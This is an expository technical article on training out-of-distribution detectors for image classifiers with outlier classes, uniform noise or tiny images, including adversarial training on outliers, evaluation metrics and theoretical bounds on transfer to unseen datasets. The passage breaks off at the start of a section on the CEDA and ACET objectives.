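# Training out-of-distribution detectors adversarially on tiny images or uniform noise, and how well they transfer to unseen datasets

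## Out-of-distribution detection and the extra outlier class

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning model's training data. In image recognition, the model is usually a classifier, a neural network that sorts images into a fixed list of K classes. Images from the same source as its training data are in-distribution, and all others are OOD. OOD images usually show none of the K classes. For example, a classifier trained to distinguish ten kinds of animals and vehicles might receive a photograph of a house number, a close-up of a brick wall or static from a broken sensor. A detector should flag such inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's label.

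Some detectors train on both labelled pictures and *training outliers*, which are images the network should learn to reject. Nobody knows in advance which foreign images will turn up in use, so the outliers come from a *surrogate distribution* that stands in for them. Researchers have mostly used random noise or 80 Million Tiny Images, a huge collection of thumbnail photographs from the web. Some also alter each outlier before training on it, so that it fools the current network as badly as possible. It is still an open question how well detectors trained on noise or thumbnails *transfer*, meaning how well they also reject images from *unseen sets*, datasets that supplied none of their training outliers.

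In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) argued for testing detectors on unseen datasets. A detector trained to tell dataset A from dataset B may learn only the differences between those two, and testing it on more images from B will then overstate its ability. They therefore measured accuracy on a third dataset, and found that the accuracy of existing methods fell quickly towards chance as images grew from thumbnails to realistic sizes. Much of the work on training with outliers uses thumbnails, so its results may not hold for larger images.

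### Why a classifier cannot answer "none of these"

For an image x, a K-class network computes K numbers, the scores f₁(x) to f_K(x). The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Each probability is positive and together they add up to one. If three classes have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Scores of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, because only the differences between scores matter. An image that matches all three classes very badly can therefore still get a 67% probability for one of them. Shafaei and colleagues illustrate this with several well-known networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos. The networks assign an image of an unknown class a high probability of belonging to some arbitrary known class.

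The simplest detector flags an image if the largest of its K probabilities falls below a threshold. This works to a degree, because trained networks tend to give in-distribution images a higher top probability than foreign ones, an observation that Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, credit to Hendrycks and Gimpel. In one of Liang et al.'s tests, a threshold that accepted 95% of the in-distribution photographs also accepted 34.7% of the foreign ones. Their own method, ODIN, rescales the scores and slightly perturbs the input before applying the threshold, which cut the figure to 4.3%. But they tuned ODIN on 1,000 held-out images from the same foreign dataset, which isn't possible when the foreign inputs are unknown in advance.

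Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that, under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input eventually pushes a ReLU network's confidence towards 100%. ReLU networks, a very common type, divide the space of inputs into finitely many regions and apply one linear formula in each. An input multiplied by larger and larger factors eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the gap between the top score and the others grows in proportion to the factor, so the top softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem does not apply directly to images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because pixel brightness has a ceiling. They still took it as a reason to change the training instead of relying on corrections to the finished network's output.

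### Three formats for training outliers

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set out in one notation the main ways to put outliers into the training.

The *outlier class* is an extra output, class K+1, added to a classifier with K known classes. Some papers call it a background or reject class. Every training outlier is labeled K+1, and the classifier is trained in the usual way. At test time, the probability of class K+1 is the outlier score. A user can instead use the largest probability among the K known classes, as in the plain threshold detector. The two scores can rank images differently because the second also drops when an in-distribution image is hard to classify.

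*Uniform-target training* keeps the K outputs and changes what the network should do with them. On an outlier, every known class should get probability 1/K. The best-known version is Outlier Exposure, from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. For a labelled image x of class y and an outlier x′, the training minimises

$$-\log p_y(x) \;+\; \lambda \left( -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x') \right)$$

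The first term is the ordinary classification loss. With ten classes, the bracket is smallest, at about 2.30, when all ten probabilities equal 0.1. If the network gives one class 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, the bracket rises to about 4.15. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.5 for images and mostly used the method to briefly fine-tune a classifier that was already trained. As before, the detector flags an input as out-of-distribution when its top probability falls below a threshold.

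A *yes/no discriminator* has a single output, the estimated probability that an image is in-distribution. It is trained on in-distribution images labeled "yes" and outliers labeled "no", and does not use the class labels. A normal K-class classifier predicts the class. This classifier can be a separate network or can be trained jointly with the discriminator, a variant that Bitterwolf and colleagues found competitive. Even with unlimited data, the three formats do not all produce the same ranking of images.

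In 2018, Shafaei and colleagues doubted that a network could learn a reliable "None" class, though they conceded that the approach might do reasonably well on small images. They asked whether the class should include every possible array of pixels or only natural photographs, how a finite sample could capture its diversity, and how much larger the network would have to be. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded from experiments that same year that training on a sufficiently diverse set of real images teaches a network cues that also help it detect outliers it hasn't seen.

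### Adversarial examples and the outlier class of 2017

Letting a classifier decline an input is an older idea than training it on outliers. With a "reject option", the classifier can abstain but incurs a fixed penalty when it does. It decides when to abstain using either a threshold on its prediction or a rejection rule learned together with the classes. Shafaei and colleagues note that designers check the rule on one fixed distribution, so there is no guarantee that it will reject inputs from another.

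The extra class came into use against another kind of unwanted input, the adversarial example, which is an image that someone has altered slightly, often invisibly to a human, so that the network misclassifies it. The altered image is x + δ, where x is the original and δ is the change to its pixels. To find δ, an attacker with access to the network computes the gradient, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel moves the output toward an error. The fast gradient sign method takes a single large step in that direction.

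In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) added an "outlier class" for adversarial examples. They trained an ordinary network, computed adversarial examples against it, and then trained a new network with one extra output. Two thirds of each training batch were clean images with their usual labels, and one third were adversarial examples with the outlier label. They tested the new network on fresh attacks computed against it.

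On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the new network assigned at least 99.78% of fast-gradient examples to the outlier class, at perturbation sizes both smaller and larger than the one used in training. It detected 83.76% of examples from an attack that changes only a few influential pixels. Accuracy on clean digits fell from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%. On one of the three datasets, the network missed many of the attacks, although an attacker needed a perturbation 150% larger to succeed.

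In a footnote, Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that later work defeated the defence with attacks that search harder for a good perturbation. They generated their adversarial examples only once, against an earlier network rather than the final one. Generating new examples against the current network at every training step fixes that particular weakness.

### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training on outliers

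The standard tool for generating them is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker first fixes a radius ε that limits the size of the perturbation. Size is usually measured in the maximum norm, which means no pixel may change by more than ε. For a training outlier z, the procedure is as follows.

1. Start at z, or at a random point within the radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the network's highest class probability with respect to every pixel.
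3. Move each pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises this probability.
4. Pull back any pixel that has drifted more than ε from its value in z or left the valid range of brightness. This is the projection.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times and keep the result that looks most in-distribution to the network.

The network then trains on the altered outlier, with the same target as before: the outlier class or the uniform distribution. In formal terms the attack approximates the inner maximum in

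$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z} \left[ \max_{\|u - z\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, u) \right]$$

where θ stands for the network's weights and L for the loss on outliers. Training on labelled images continues alongside. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which established this min-max form for ordinary classification, justifies the procedure with Danskin's theorem: at the point where the inner maximum lies, the gradient of the loss is a valid direction for improving the weights. The theorem assumes smooth functions and an exact maximum, and a ReLU network under PGD provides neither, so the case rests on the observation that the training loss does go down. The paper calls PGD the strongest attack using local first-order information. A detector that withstands it may still fail against some other search within the same radius.

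Hein and colleagues explicitly distinguished training on outliers from training on worst-case outliers. Their plain method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), trains for low confidence on noise images, but the resulting networks remained highly confident on inputs right next to those images. Their adversarial method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), replaces each noise image with the result of 40 PGD steps of size 0.0075, within a radius of 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The steps add up to exactly the radius, so a pixel that starts at its original value reaches the edge only if every step moves it in the same direction. At test time they attacked with 200 steps.

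The phrase "adversarially trained" can refer to several procedures, and the differences matter for what a result means.

| Procedure | Images that the attack alters | Training target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training | In-distribution images | Their correct class |
| The outlier class of Grosse and colleagues | In-distribution images | Class K+1 |
| Plain training on outliers (CEDA, Outlier Exposure) | None | Uniform distribution |
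| Adversarial training on outliers (ACET) | Training outliers | Uniform distribution, or class K+1 in other versions |

Hein and colleagues note that if the outliers and the in-distribution data overlap, the adversarial search around an outlier could land on a genuine in-distribution image, which the network would then learn to reject. The chance of this is close to zero with noise, but harder to dismiss with tiny images, because CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the usual in-distribution datasets, were drawn from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection.

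### The datasets

Most experiments draw on the same few image collections.

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat, frog, ship and truck, with 10,000 of them set aside for testing.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images in 100 other classes, among them pickup trucks, which CIFAR-10 leaves out of both "automobile" and "truck".
- SVHN contains 32-by-32 colour pictures of house numbers, in ten classes for the digits.
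- LSUN contains photographs of ten kinds of scene; Liang and colleagues cropped or shrank its 10,000 test images to CIFAR size.
- Places365 contains about 1.8 million photographs of scenes in 365 classes.
- Textures contains close-up photographs of surfaces and patterns.
- Tiny ImageNet is a 200-class part of ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels. Despite the name it has nothing to do with Tiny Images.
- 80 Million Tiny Images holds about 79 million web photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, gathered automatically with nouns from WordNet, a lexical database of English.

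The difficulty of detecting an unseen dataset as out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the classifier's training data. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Bitterwolf and colleagues count CIFAR-100 as near OOD because its images closely resemble those in CIFAR-10, and they count SVHN and noise as far OOD.

Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes both CIFAR sets, the most common in-distribution data, as labelled subsets of 80 Million Tiny Images, which is also the most common source of natural outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every image that appears in either CIFAR set before they used the collection, but this presumably left many other photographs of cats and trucks. The shared origin also makes CIFAR-100 a less independent unseen set than SVHN for a detector trained on tiny images.

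The 80 Million Tiny Images dataset is no longer available. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large image datasets*, found racist and misogynistic slurs among its roughly 76,000 category names. After press coverage of their preprint, the creators, Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman, withdrew the dataset in a letter that Fox News' *MIT pulls massive AI dataset over racist, misogynistic content* (2020) dates to Monday, 29 June 2020. According to their explanation, reproduced in The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset that teaches AI systems to use racist, misogynistic* (2020), the slurs came in with the WordNet nouns, and the images were too many and too small for manual inspection to guarantee the removal of every offensive one. The creators said the dataset would stay offline and asked researchers to delete their copies. Training on outliers never needed the category names, but researchers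 who honour the request can no longer repeat the older experiments exactly.

### AUROC and the two meanings of FPR95

The most common metric for OOD detection is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD image gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen in-distribution image, with ties counted as half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

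AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one in-distribution and one OOD image, in which the OOD image has the higher outlier score, with ties counted as half. Suppose a detector gives three in-distribution images the scores 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three OOD images the scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The OOD image at 0.4 scores higher than two of the in-distribution images, for 2 points. The one at 0.6 scores higher than two and ties with the third, for 2.5. The one at 0.9 scores higher than all three, for 3. The total is 7.5 out of nine pairs, an AUROC of 83%. Only the order of the scores matters, so papers that use different scoring formulas can report AUROC on the same scale.

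FPR95 measures errors at a single strict threshold, but papers define it in two ways. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of the OOD images, then report the share of in-distribution images that it wrongly flags. Liang and colleagues set it so that the detector keeps 95% of the in-distribution images, then report the share of OOD images that it wrongly accepts. With only three images in each group, 95% means all three. Under the first definition, the example detector must flag every score from 0.4 upwards, so it wrongly flags one of the three in-distribution images and its FPR95 is 33%. Under the second, it can flag only scores above 0.6, so it accepts two of the three OOD images and its FPR95 is 67%.

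AUROC is the same whichever class counts as positive, because it measures how often a detector correctly ranks a pair of one in-distribution and one OOD image. It is therefore unaffected by Hendrycks and colleagues treating OOD images as positive while Liang and colleagues treat in-distribution images as positive. This makes AUROC the best measure for comparing papers, provided that they use the same in-distribution data and the same unseen sets. However, a detector with a high AUROC can still accept many OOD images at a practical threshold. The plain confidence threshold that Liang and colleagues used as the baseline for ODIN had an AUROC of 95.3% but accepted 34.7% of the OOD images.

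## What theory says the outlier class learns

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, training with an outlier class would produce a function determined by the in-distribution data and the surrogate distribution. We can use this ideal function to work out which out-of-distribution inputs the outlier class should catch and how much that depends on the choice of outliers. Real networks differ from it, mostly where they had few or no training examples.

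### The ideal output

Let p_in(x) be the density of the in-distribution data at x, meaning how thickly such images cluster around x, and let p_out(x) be the density of the surrogate distribution. Training draws in-distribution images with weight w_in and outliers with weight w_out, and the two weights add up to one. Suppose the network gives class K+1 the probability q at x. An in-distribution image then costs −log(1−q), plus a term for telling the K known classes apart that doesn't involve q. An outlier costs −log q. The part of the expected loss at x that depends on q is

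$$-\,w_{in}\,p_{in}(x)\,\log(1-q)\;-\;w_{out}\,p_{out}(x)\,\log q$$

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the best value:

$$q^*(x) = \frac{w_{out}\,p_{out}(x)}{w_{in}\,p_{in}(x) + w_{out}\,p_{out}(x)}$$

The outlier class learns what share of the training examples near an input x are outliers. This share depends only on the in-distribution and outlier training data, not on unfamiliar inputs in general. If an input resembles neither group, both groups have tiny densities there, and its outlier probability depends on which density is larger.

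Dividing through by w_in p_out(x) shows that q* depends on x only through the density ratio p_in(x)/p_out(x). The relative weight λ = w_out/w_in changes the probabilities but not their order. At a density ratio of 1, the outlier probability is 50% for λ = 1 and 67% for λ = 2. Bitterwolf and colleagues proved that two scores have the same AUROC for every pair of distributions exactly when one is a strictly increasing function of the other, in which case they also have the same FPR95. In the ideal case, the number of outliers per batch therefore affects which threshold to use but not how well the detector separates inliers from outliers.

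### The same ratio in the other formats

A yes/no discriminator learns r(x) = 1 − q*(x), the probability that x is in-distribution, so it ranks images exactly as the outlier class does.

Uniform-target training has no output for "outlier", but the ratio is still there. Around x, a fraction r of the training examples (with λ as the relative weight) have ordinary class labels, and a fraction 1 − r have the uniform target. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs the average of its targets. Bitterwolf and colleagues accordingly derive the ideal probability of class y as

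$$p_y(x) = r(x)\,P(y \mid x, \text{in}) + \frac{1 - r(x)}{K}$$

where P(y | x, in) is the probability of class y if x is in-distribution. Let m(x) be the largest of these class probabilities. The three scores a user might read off are then:

- r, from the discriminator or from one minus the outlier-class probability;
- r·m, from the largest known-class probability of a network with an outlier class;
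- r·(m − 1/K) + 1/K, from the largest probability of a network with a uniform target.

The density ratio can rank images differently from class confidence, meaning how certain the class is if the image is in-distribution. In a hypothetical ten-class problem, image A is certainly a cat if it is in-distribution, but the density ratio leaves it uncertain whether it is. Image B is very likely in-distribution but could be a cat or a dog.

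| | r | m | Score r | Score r·m | Uniform-target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Image B | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.53 |

The discriminator rates B clearly higher than A as an in-distribution image, and the product r·m rates B slightly higher, but the uniform-target score ranks A first. Subtracting 1/K gives the classifier more influence on the ranking. At the extreme, if an in-distribution image fits all ten classes equally well, m is 0.1 and the uniform-target score is 0.1 whatever r is, so the detector cannot tell that image from an outlier.

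If the test-time outliers come from the surrogate distribution, r is the best possible score, and mixing in m can only hurt. On unseen sets, m provides a fallback when the surrogate doesn't help. If r is close to 1 on a foreign image, both mixed scores reduce to m, which is the plain confidence threshold. Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend r·m as the safest option when nothing is known about the test-time outliers, although the score formats mostly performed alike in their experiments.

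Energy-based detection also fits this scheme. It uses the energy −log Σ exp(f_k(x)), which depends on the overall level of the class scores f_k(x) and not only on their differences. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 have an energy of −2.4, while −8, −9 and −10 have an energy of 7.6, although the softmax probabilities are identical. Training pushes the energy below one margin on in-distribution images and above another on outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues showed that the ideal energy is a linear, decreasing function of r, so it too ranks images as the discriminator does.

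These results hold in the limit of unlimited data. Bitterwolf and colleagues caution that convergence to that limit can be arbitrarily slow, and that each method may have its own biases with finite data. But the formats share so much in the limit that the choice of surrogate distribution should matter more than the choice of format.

### A one-dimensional example

In a simplified example, each input is a single number instead of an image. The in-distribution data follow N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and training draws equally from in-distribution data and outliers. The distribution is symmetric around 0, and about 99.7% of its values lie between −3 and 3, so a detector should treat −3 and 3 as equally suspicious.

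Suppose first that the outliers follow N(3,1). The logarithm of the ratio p_out/p_in is

$$\frac{x^2 - (x-3)^2}{2} = 3x - 4.5$$

At x = −3 this is −13.5, so the ideal outlier class gives −3 an outlier probability of about e^(−13.5), or 0.0000014. If the outliers are instead uniform on the interval from −10 to 10, their density is 1/20 = 0.05 throughout it. The in-distribution density at −3 is 0.0044, so the outlier probability is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.0044), or about 0.92.

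| Input x | Outlier probability, surrogate N(3,1) | Outlier probability, uniform surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.0000014 | 0.92 |
| 0 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.989 | 0.92 |

With the N(3,1) surrogate, the detector is more certain that −3 is in-distribution than that 0 is, although 0 is the most typical in-distribution value. It has learned that values further left are more likely to be in-distribution, because that rule is enough to separate these two groups. Testing on held-out outliers from N(3,1) would not reveal the error, and more training data would only make the detector more certain about −3.

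The uniform surrogate also has a limitation. Its density at 11 is zero, while the normal density there is tiny but positive, so the ideal outlier probability at 11 is exactly 0. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore advise using a surrogate distribution that covers the whole input space. Pixel values are bounded, so uniform noise over their full range covers every possible image.

### Uniform noise as the neutral surrogate

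With uniform noise as the outlier class, p_out(x) is the same constant c everywhere, and the ideal in-distribution probability becomes p_in(x)/(p_in(x) + λc). This increases with p_in(x), so an ideal detector ranks inputs by in-distribution density and flags exactly those where in-distribution data are rare. Uniform noise favors no direction in input space, which makes it the natural choice when we know nothing about the out-of-distribution inputs the detector will face.

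This choice also minimises the volume of input space that the detector accepts. In the one-dimensional example, a detector that thresholds the density and keeps 95% of in-distribution values accepts −1.96 to 1.96, or 20% of the interval from −10 to 10. The detector trained with outliers from N(3,1) also keeps 95%, but it accepts everything below 1.64, or 58% of the interval.

However, volume depends on how the inputs are encoded. If a camera stores the square of each brightness value b, the density at b changes by a factor of 1/(2b), which is 5 at b = 0.1 and 0.56 at b = 0.9. Two images can therefore swap density ranks when only the encoding changes, and uniform noise is neutral only relative to one particular encoding.

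### Density as a misleading score for images

Hendrycks and colleagues tested density directly as an outlier score, using PixelCNN++, a network that estimates an image's density by predicting its pixels one after another. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and flagged images with low estimated density. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they measured an AUROC of 15.8%, far below chance. In about 84% of pairs of one SVHN image and one CIFAR-10 image, the SVHN image had the higher estimated density.

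On the other test sets, AUROC ranged from 100% for Gaussian noise to 44.2% for noise in which each pixel value takes one of two extremes at random. It was 93.2% for synthetic blobs, between 69% and 77% for textures and the two scene datasets, and 52.4% for CIFAR-100. Hendrycks and colleagues then fine-tuned the density model on tiny images as outliers, with a loss that requires an outlier's density to be lower than an in-distribution image's by a set margin. This raised the AUROC on SVHN to 75.8% and the mean over eight test sets from 65.8% to 83.7%.

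PixelCNN++ only estimates the density, so part of the failure may come from errors in the estimate. But even an exact density can mislead when the inputs have many dimensions. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 brightness values. If 3,072 numbers are drawn independently from N(0,1), their joint density is highest where all of them are zero, but the distance of a random draw from that point is almost always between 53 and 58. A detector that thresholds the exact density would still rate the all-zero input as the most in-distribution. For photographs, the counterpart would be a bland image with little detail, which has a high density but doesn't look like a typical member of the dataset.

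The density-ratio result suggests another explanation for the failure on SVHN. Thresholding density is equivalent to discriminating between the training distribution and uniform noise. Many house-number images show plain digits on plain backgrounds, so they look even less like noise than a busy photograph does. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude more generally that a discriminator between some classes of natural images and uniform noise is unlikely to provide much information about images of other classes.

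### One cue separates noise from photographs

The ideal detector for uniform noise would at least capture the in-distribution density. A trained network need not learn even that, because noise samples never come close to photographs. In the one-dimensional example, one in five uniform outliers lands between −2 and 2, among the in-distribution data, and these samples determine where the boundary should be. For images, the probability that a single value in a noise image lies within 0.3 of the corresponding value in a given photograph, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, is at most 0.6. The probability that all 3,072 values do is at most 0.6 to the power of 3,072, which is less than 10⁻⁶⁸¹. With no outliers near the photographs, the training loss is almost the same for every boundary that passes between the two groups.

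An illustrative calculation, not a published result, shows how a detector could separate uniform noise from photographs using only the mean squared brightness difference between horizontally neighbouring pixels, taken within each colour channel. For independent uniform values between 0 and 1, the expected squared difference is twice the variance, so 2 × 1/12 = 1/6, or about 0.167. A 32-by-32 colour image contains 2,976 such pairs, so the mean has a standard deviation of only about 0.004 across noise images. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar. If they typically differ by 0.1, the mean is about 0.01, which is 38 standard deviations below the value for noise. A detector that flags every image with a mean above 0.1 would make practically no errors in training. It would also accept house numbers, textures and scenes as in-distribution, since those are about as smooth as the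 in-distribution photographs.

When Hendrycks and colleagues used images distorted with noise as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised their statistical pattern and became no better at detecting new kinds of OOD images. In text, easy cues for telling the outliers from the in-distribution data also led to weaker detectors, and preprocessing the outliers to resemble the in-distribution text improved detection significantly.

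Adversarial training on outliers can take this cue away. Suppose the attacker moves every pixel towards mid-grey, by at most 0.3. All values between 0.2 and 0.8 then become exactly 0.5, which is 60% of the pixels, and the rest end up between 0.3 and 0.7. For a radius ε below 0.5, the average squared difference after this attack is

$$\frac{4}{3}\left(\frac{1}{2} - \epsilon\right)^3$$

For ε = 0.3 this is about 0.011, roughly the value assumed for the photograph. A network relying only on this cue would accept the altered noise, take a large loss, and have to find other features. But the cue survives at ε = 0.03, where the average falls only to 0.138, and at ε = 1/255, one step on the usual 256-level scale, where it falls only to 0.163.

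A network that loses one shortcut can still avoid learning what photographs look like. The altered noise is smoother but still contains no objects or edges, and some other simple statistic may separate it from photographs just as well. Hein and colleagues, whose ACET method uses a radius of 0.3, noted that their noise images did not resemble CIFAR-10 images before or after the adversarial changes. They also smoothed their noise before training, which weakens the neighbouring-pixel cue even without an attack.

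### Confidence far from the data

Where training examples are absent, a network's output depends on its architecture. For ReLU networks, the theorem by Hein and colleagues on scaled-up inputs covers very large distances. On each linear region, the network computes f(x) = Vx + a, where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a vector of offsets. Suppose that in no region V has two identical rows. Then for almost every input x and every small number η > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that

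$$p_k(\alpha x) \ge 1 - \eta$$

and the probability of class k tends to 1 as α grows.

The proof follows a ray from the origin through x.

1. Every linear region is a convex polytope, so it contains the straight line between any two of its points. The ray therefore cannot leave a region and later come back to it.
2. There are finitely many regions, so the ray changes region only finitely often and stays in the last one forever.
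3. In that last region, the score of class k at αx is α⟨v_k, x⟩ + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. Each score is a straight line in α with slope ⟨v_k, x⟩.
4. Because no two rows are identical, one class has the steepest slope for all x outside a set of zero volume. Its lead over every other class grows without limit, and its softmax probability tends to 1.

For instance, if a class's score starts 3 points behind that of its only rival but gains 0.5 points on it per unit of α, the two scores are equal at α = 6. At α = 20, the class leads by 7 points and has a probability of 99.9%. If all scores are divided by a constant, as in ODIN, the class still reaches that probability, but at a larger α.

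Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, which behave differently. The scores of these networks are sums of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training points. Far from all training points, every bump is close to zero, so all K scores are nearly equal and each class gets a probability of about 1/K.

Pixel values are bounded, so all of the theorem's high-confidence inputs may lie outside the range of valid images. The theorem therefore allows a ReLU network to have low confidence on every valid image that is out-of-distribution.

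Hein and colleagues measured how much scaling it takes in practice by multiplying uniform noise images by increasing factors until the network reached 99.9% confidence. For normally trained networks, the median factor was 1.5 on MNIST, 8.1 on CIFAR-10, 9.9 on CIFAR-100 and 28.1 on SVHN. ACET raised the median to 45.3 on CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 on CIFAR-100. They then clipped the scaled images back to valid brightness. The normally trained CIFAR-10 network was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of them, and the ACET network on 3.4%. These percentages are not strictly comparable, because each network was tested at its own scaling factor. Clipping sets about 88% of pixel values to maximum brightness at a factor of 8.1, and about 98% at 45.3. Still, the normally trained network's result shows that the problem also occurs on valid images.

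### The theorem with an outlier class

The proof works for any number of outputs, so it also holds for a network with K+1 classes. Along almost every ray, one of the K+1 probabilities tends to 1. It may be the probability of the outlier class, which a detector should predict with certainty far from the data.

A small ReLU network shows that this can happen in every direction. Its input is a single number x. Two known classes get the scores x/2 and −x/2, and the outlier class gets |x| − 2, which a ReLU network can compute because |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The network meets the theorem's condition, and it rejects every distant input because the outlier class has the highest score whenever |x| is above 4. The outlier class's probability is 95% at x = ±10 and 99.97% at x = ±20.

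Uniform-target training, by contrast, cannot reach its target far from the data, because the target is a probability of 1/K for every class and the theorem rules that out along almost every ray. Hein and colleagues remark that a reject option will obviously not help to detect such inputs. This is correct for a rule that abstains when a K-class network has low confidence, because the network's confidence on these inputs is high, but it does not apply to an extra class with its own score.

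The theorem does not determine which class wins, though, and training may favor the wrong one. With the N(3,1) surrogate from the earlier example, the ideal outlier score, relative to the in-distribution score, is 3x − 4.5, a straight line that a ReLU network can represent exactly. The line keeps falling to the left, so the network accepts −1,000 as in-distribution with near-total certainty. With the uniform surrogate, the ideal relative score between −10 and 10 is x²/2 − 2.08, a parabola that a ReLU network approximates with straight pieces. If the outermost pieces keep their slope, the network also rejects inputs beyond ±10, where it saw no outliers in training. An outlier class can thus extrapolate correctly if the outliers surround the in-distribution data, but it may fail in any direction where they are missing.

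### A bound on the error for unseen outliers

The remaining theoretical question is how far a low error on training outliers limits the error on an unseen set. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, studied it for ALOE, a method that trains on perturbed in-distribution images and perturbed outliers. Their measure of error allows for an attacker. Let G be a detector that accepts or rejects each image, P the in-distribution data and Q a distribution of OOD images. The detection error is

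$$L(P, Q; G) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[ R_P(G) + M_Q(G) \right]$$

R_P(G) is the probability that some allowed perturbation causes G to reject a random image from P, and M_Q(G) is the probability that some allowed perturbation causes G to accept a random image from Q. A detector that accepts everything or rejects everything has an error of 50%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that training on perturbed outliers helps to control the error on an unseen distribution, provided that it and the surrogate distribution have a small divergence "w.r.t. the hypothesis". The divergence thus depends on the detectors under consideration as well as on the two sets of images. A simple bound of this type follows from the definition of the error alone. Let U be the surrogate distribution and H the set of detectors that the network can represent. Since R_P(G) is the same for both,

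$$L(P, Q; G) \;\le\; L(P, U; G) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\, \sup_{G' \in H} \left| M_Q(G') - M_U(G') \right|$$

The supremum is the divergence term, the largest gap between the acceptance rates on Q and U that any detector in H can produce. If this gap is small, good performance on the surrogate carries over to the other distribution.

The one-dimensional example shows how large the divergence term can be. Without the attacker, and with N(3,1) as the surrogate, a detector G that accepts everything below 1.5 wrongly rejects 6.7% of in-distribution values and wrongly accepts 6.7% of surrogate outliers, so its error is 6.7%. G also accepts nearly all unseen outliers from N(−3,1), which raises its error to 53.3%, slightly worse than accepting every input. If H is the set of all detectors with a single cut-off, the divergence is 0.997 and the bound is 56.5%. The bound is correct and close to the actual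 error, but it is too high to guarantee useful detection.

Nobody can compute the divergence in advance, because it depends on Q. One could estimate it with a sample from Q, but then Q would no longer be unseen, and the sample would be more useful as training data. Taking the worst case over all possible Q does not help, because H will usually contain some detector that rejects the surrogate images and accepts some other kind of foreign image. That raises the divergence to its maximum of 1 and the bound above 50%. Flexible networks make this worse. If a network could learn to tell tiny images from house numbers perfectly, the divergence between those two is already 1. Chen and colleagues define the ideal objective as a sum of errors over all distributions sufficiently different from the in-distribution data, and note that it can be intractable to optimise without prior knowledge of those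 distributions.

Adversarial training provides a guarantee for a narrow group of unseen distributions, those that can be produced by changing each image from U by at most ε. The attacker could have reached every image in such a distribution Q, so the detector accepts unattacked images from Q no more often than the attacker succeeds on U. This holds without any estimate of the divergence. But Chen and colleagues use a default radius of 1/255, so each unseen image would have to match a surrogate image to within one brightness level at every pixel. ACET's radius of 0.3 loosens the condition, but photographs still do not meet it, because noise is very unlikely to come that close to one. Any wider transfer has to come from the features that the network happens to learn.

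*Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) gives a later bound that splits the error of a detector trained on outliers into several terms. These include the error on the training data, a part that further optimisation can reduce, penalties for a flexible network and a finite sample, and a distribution-shift error. The finite-sample penalty is √(ln(1/δ)/2M), where M is the number of training examples and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With 50,000 examples and a risk of 5%, it is only about 0.005. The distribution-shift error covers a narrower set of detectors than the earlier bound, only those that are ideal for the training outliers. It measures how far such a detector can be, in the worst case, from one that is ideal for the real OOD data.

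When the training outliers are uniform noise, a detector that only averages squared differences between neighbouring pixels is nearly ideal in training. It misclassifies nearly every house number in SVHN, so the distribution-shift error is close to its maximum. Adding smooth photographs to the outliers rules out this detector and every other one that only recognises noise. As long as some detector can still handle all the outliers, adding new kinds can only shrink the set of ideal detectors, so the worst case can only improve. The bound does not show how much it improves on a particular unseen set.

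## Experiments with noise as the outliers

Uniform noise is in theory the neutral surrogate for outliers, but a network can separate it from photographs with one simple cue and learn little else. Hein and colleagues trained on noise in the experiments that introduced adversarial training on outliers, but they smoothed it and used a uniform target instead of an outlier class. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about an outlier class trained on raw uniform noise.

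### CEDA and ACET

Both of their methods minimise the same objective. For N labelled images x_i with classes y_i, and noise images z, it is

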